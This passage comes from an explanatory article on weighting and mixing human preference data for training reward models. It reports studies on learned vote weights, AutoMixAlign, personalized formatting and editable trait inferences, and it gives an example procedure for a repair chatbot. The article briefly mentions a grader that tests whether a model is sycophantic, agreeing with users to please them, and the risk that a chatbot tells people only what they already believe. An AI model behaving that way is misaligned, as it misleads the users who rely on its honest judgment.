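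A vote gains weight if learning from it also reduces the model's penalty on the target set. An early vote affects what the model learns from later ones, so Driss and colleagues calculate the derivative through long stretches of training. Looking only one training step ahead worked much less well.

The training data was 155,577 Arena votes, and the target was 6,796 preferences on math, science and coding. On a separate test set of the same kind as the target, learned weights reduced the penalty by 15% compared with equal weights, to 0.578. In another run, the penalty fell from 0.663 to 0.557, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the right choice rose from about 52% to 57%. A model that gave every response a 50% chance would score 0.693, so the equally weighted model learned very little about these preferences from the Arena votes.

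The method also handled careless or dishonest votes well. When the researchers mixed in 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, the learned weights of those examples drifted downward. The researchers also tested AI labels from Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with 68% of the human votes. Adding these labels to a smaller set of human ones improved the results only with learned weights.

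The target set has norms of its own. The math pairs reward correct answers, which few people would object to. But the science and coding pairs come from Scale AI annotators with a relevant degree or work experience, so they may also reflect professional tastes in how to explain things. An Arena vote for a breezy explanation could lose weight because it doesn't help predict those annotators' choices, even if the voter chose carefully. If the target came from HH-RLHF, votes for jokes would probably lose weight without anyone deciding that they should.

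Which votes are most valuable depends on the target. In one experiment, the goal was for a reward model to rank chatbots as Arena's voters did. Learning weights for the votes with that goal raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.54 to 0.63.

Automatic selection can also change a dataset's norms without anyone noticing. Driss and colleagues compared their method with older ones that keep only the examples that look most useful. The shorter response won 40% of the time in the full Arena data, but 81% of the time in the top tenth chosen by TracIn, one of the older methods. The resulting reward model did far worse on the test. Developers should check which traits win before and after any reweighting.

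The weights can also overfit a small target set. When the target was 3,000 Arena votes on expert-level prompts, the first few adjustments improved results on new examples, but later ones made them worse because the weights had begun to fit peculiarities of those votes.

Not all trusted data has to go into the target, though. With a fixed number of science and coding pairs, the researchers got the best results by using 250 as the target and training on the rest. Weights learned with a small model also improved models up to 14 times its size, which greatly reduces the compute the method needs.

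### Balancing whole datasets

Instead of trusting one target set, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, try to do justice to every dataset in a mixture. They first train a specialist model on each dataset and record its penalty on each example. Then they train one general model to come as close as possible to all the specialists. For dataset $D_i$ with specialist $\theta_i$, the general model $\theta$ solves

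$$\min_\theta \max_i \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{z \in D_i} \max\{\ell(z; \theta) - \ell(z; \theta_i),\, 0\}$$

where $\ell$ is now the penalty from direct preference optimization. If the specialist's penalty on an example is 0.40 and the general model's is 0.55, the shortfall is 0.15. If the general model's penalty is 0.35, the shortfall is zero, and the model gets no credit for doing better. Training concentrates on whichever dataset has the largest average shortfall, either by giving it more weight or by drawing more examples from it.

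Corrado and colleagues tested this on a mixture of Arena votes, coding preferences and safety preferences. The table shows three of their five tests, plus the average of all five:

| Training | Following instructions | Coding (MBPP) | Avoiding toxic text | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.3 | 49.9 | 51.6 | 39.2 |
| All data pooled | 38.6 | 50.0 | 99.9 | 51.0 |
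| Equal sampling from each dataset | 47.5 | 27.7 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| *AutoMixAlign*, adjusting weights | 48.4 | 54.3 | 95.9 | 54.4 |
| *AutoMixAlign*, adjusting sampling | 43.6 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 53.2 |

Equal sampling badly damaged coding performance, while *AutoMixAlign* improved on the starting model in all five tests. Training the specialists roughly doubles the computation, but trying many mixtures by hand would take even more.

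These datasets mostly teach different skills, so one model can come close to every specialist. That isn't possible when two sources disagree about the same reply. The sources that chose a joke 60% and 35% of the time are an example. If each specialist has learned its source's rate exactly, the general model falls equally short of both when it gives the joke about a 48% chance, however many pairs each source supplied. Ordinary pooling would give 55% if the source with the 60% rate supplied four-fifths of the pairs.

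*AutoMixAlign* thus removes the advantage of size, but it gives each dataset roughly equal influence, so a developer who splits one forum's votes into two datasets may increase that forum's share. The compromise also matches neither source, since one favors the joke, the other disfavors it, and the model's preference is close to neutral.

### Fitting one trait to each person

For some traits, nobody has to choose a single norm. Movva and colleagues looked for preferences that vary from person to person in Community Alignment by giving each rater $a$ their own coefficient for a trait:

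$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_a z + \gamma \ell), \qquad \beta_a \sim N(\beta, \tau^2)$$

Here $z$ is the strength of the trait, $\ell$ is the difference in length, $\beta$ is the average coefficient and $\tau$ measures how much raters differ. For paragraphs versus lists, $\tau$ was 0.42, nearly twice the next-highest value, 0.22.

The researchers then personalized only that trait. They fitted a shared model to the less active half of the raters. For each rater in the more active half, they used up to 16 conversations to estimate a personal coefficient, starting from the shared average so that one or two odd choices wouldn't change it much. With 16 conversations, AUC on the rater's remaining choices rose by 1.1%. It improved with fewer conversations when they contained the sharpest contrasts between paragraphs and lists.

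The 1.1% gain is small, but it comes from changing a single number per person. Movva and colleagues accept that personalizing everything at once might predict choices better. They limit personalization to formatting because a chatbot that adapted to each user's politics could tell people only what they already believe. Developers still have to decide which traits are safe to personalize, but they can do so openly, one trait at a time.

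### Editing preferences in words

Raters can also correct what a model infers from their choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked a language model for reasons to pick either of two options, such as two movies. They condensed the reasons into ten named traits, including emotional depth and humor, and linked each trait to a direction in the numbers that represent the options.

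Participants then made 20 choices. In two versions of the experiment, they saw three of the model's inferences after each choice, for example that they love emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The model combined these edits with the choices.

About 450 people took part in a study of movies and another 450 in a study of moral dilemmas. Using the ten named traits instead of ten random directions improved predictions of new choices by 6.8 percentage points for movies and 8.1 for dilemmas. People's edits improved the dilemma predictions by a further 4.5 points when they kept or removed inferences, and by 2.3 when they used the scale. For movies, edits on the scale added 2.6 points, but keeping or removing inferences produced no measurable improvement.

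Participants preferred the edited description of their movie tastes even where the edits hadn't improved the predictions. People's approval of a model's description of them is therefore weak evidence that the description is accurate.

For chatbot replies, Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method only on existing data and did not ask people to make edits. Fifteen traits captured 6% of the variation between replies, compared with 15% for the ten movie traits. A rater could still use such a model to specify that they dislike losing the advice, not the joke, if the list of traits separates the two.

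A developer can make similar adjustments for all users at once. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turns Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave, into separate scoring criteria that developers can adjust. The criteria treat overly harsh and overly soft feedback as separate faults, so correcting one needn't cause the other. To test for sycophancy, a grader compares the original reply with new replies to a version of the prompt without the user's opinion. If the substance stays the same, the model wasn't just agreeing to please the user.

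### A procedure for two sources

Suppose a team is building a chatbot for home repairs and has 20,000 pairs from a forum and 20,000 from paid contractors. Before looking at who won, the team should list the traits that differ between paired replies in each source, using a method such as Movva's. It should then calculate how often each trait wins. The figures in this table are invented:

| The reply... | Forum | Contractors | Decision | Grounds |
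|---|---|---|---|---|
| jokes instead of advising | 53% | 38% | Collect new pairs | The data can't separate the joke from the missing advice |
| has a casual tone | 57% | 44% | Ask the chatbot's own users | It is a matter of style and affects nobody else |
| warns against do-it-yourself gas repairs | 42% | 61% | Write a rule, with expert advice | A mistake could kill the neighbors |
| states a wrong load limit with confidence | 55% | 52% | Have an engineer correct the labels | It is a question of fact |
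| uses lists instead of paragraphs | 62% | 66% | Fit to each user | Tastes differ within both sources |

Sampling error can create false reversals. If only 5% of the forum's pairs differ in joking, the 53% is based on 1,000 pairs and has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the forum may have no preference about jokes. With dozens of traits to check, the team should look for reversals in one half of the data and confirm them in the other.

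The table also shows why looking only for reversals isn't enough. Both sources slightly favor the confident error, so any mix of them would too. The team should record who made each decision and why. If it later blames "the raters" for a casual tone, it can check whether they made that choice.

For the jokes, the team can build pairs like those in the proposed wine-stain experiment, which separate the effect of adding a joke from the effect of losing the advice. Raters from both sources should judge the pairs under the same instructions. With each label, the team should record the source, the date, the instructions and a code for the rater, which can be anonymous. The codes let the team check whether a handful of people account for a preference, and methods that fit groups or individuals can't work without them.

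After training, the team should test the reward model on unused pairs from each source separately, since an overall average could hide a decline on one of them. It should also check the traits directly, for instance by adding a joke to a good answer and seeing whether the score moves in the intended direction. Then it should test the finished chatbot, because Ivison and colleagues found that a better reward model didn't produce a better chatbot. Before reusing the labels for a later model, the team should have new raters judge a sample of the old pairs, because raters' standards can change within months, as they did on Arena.
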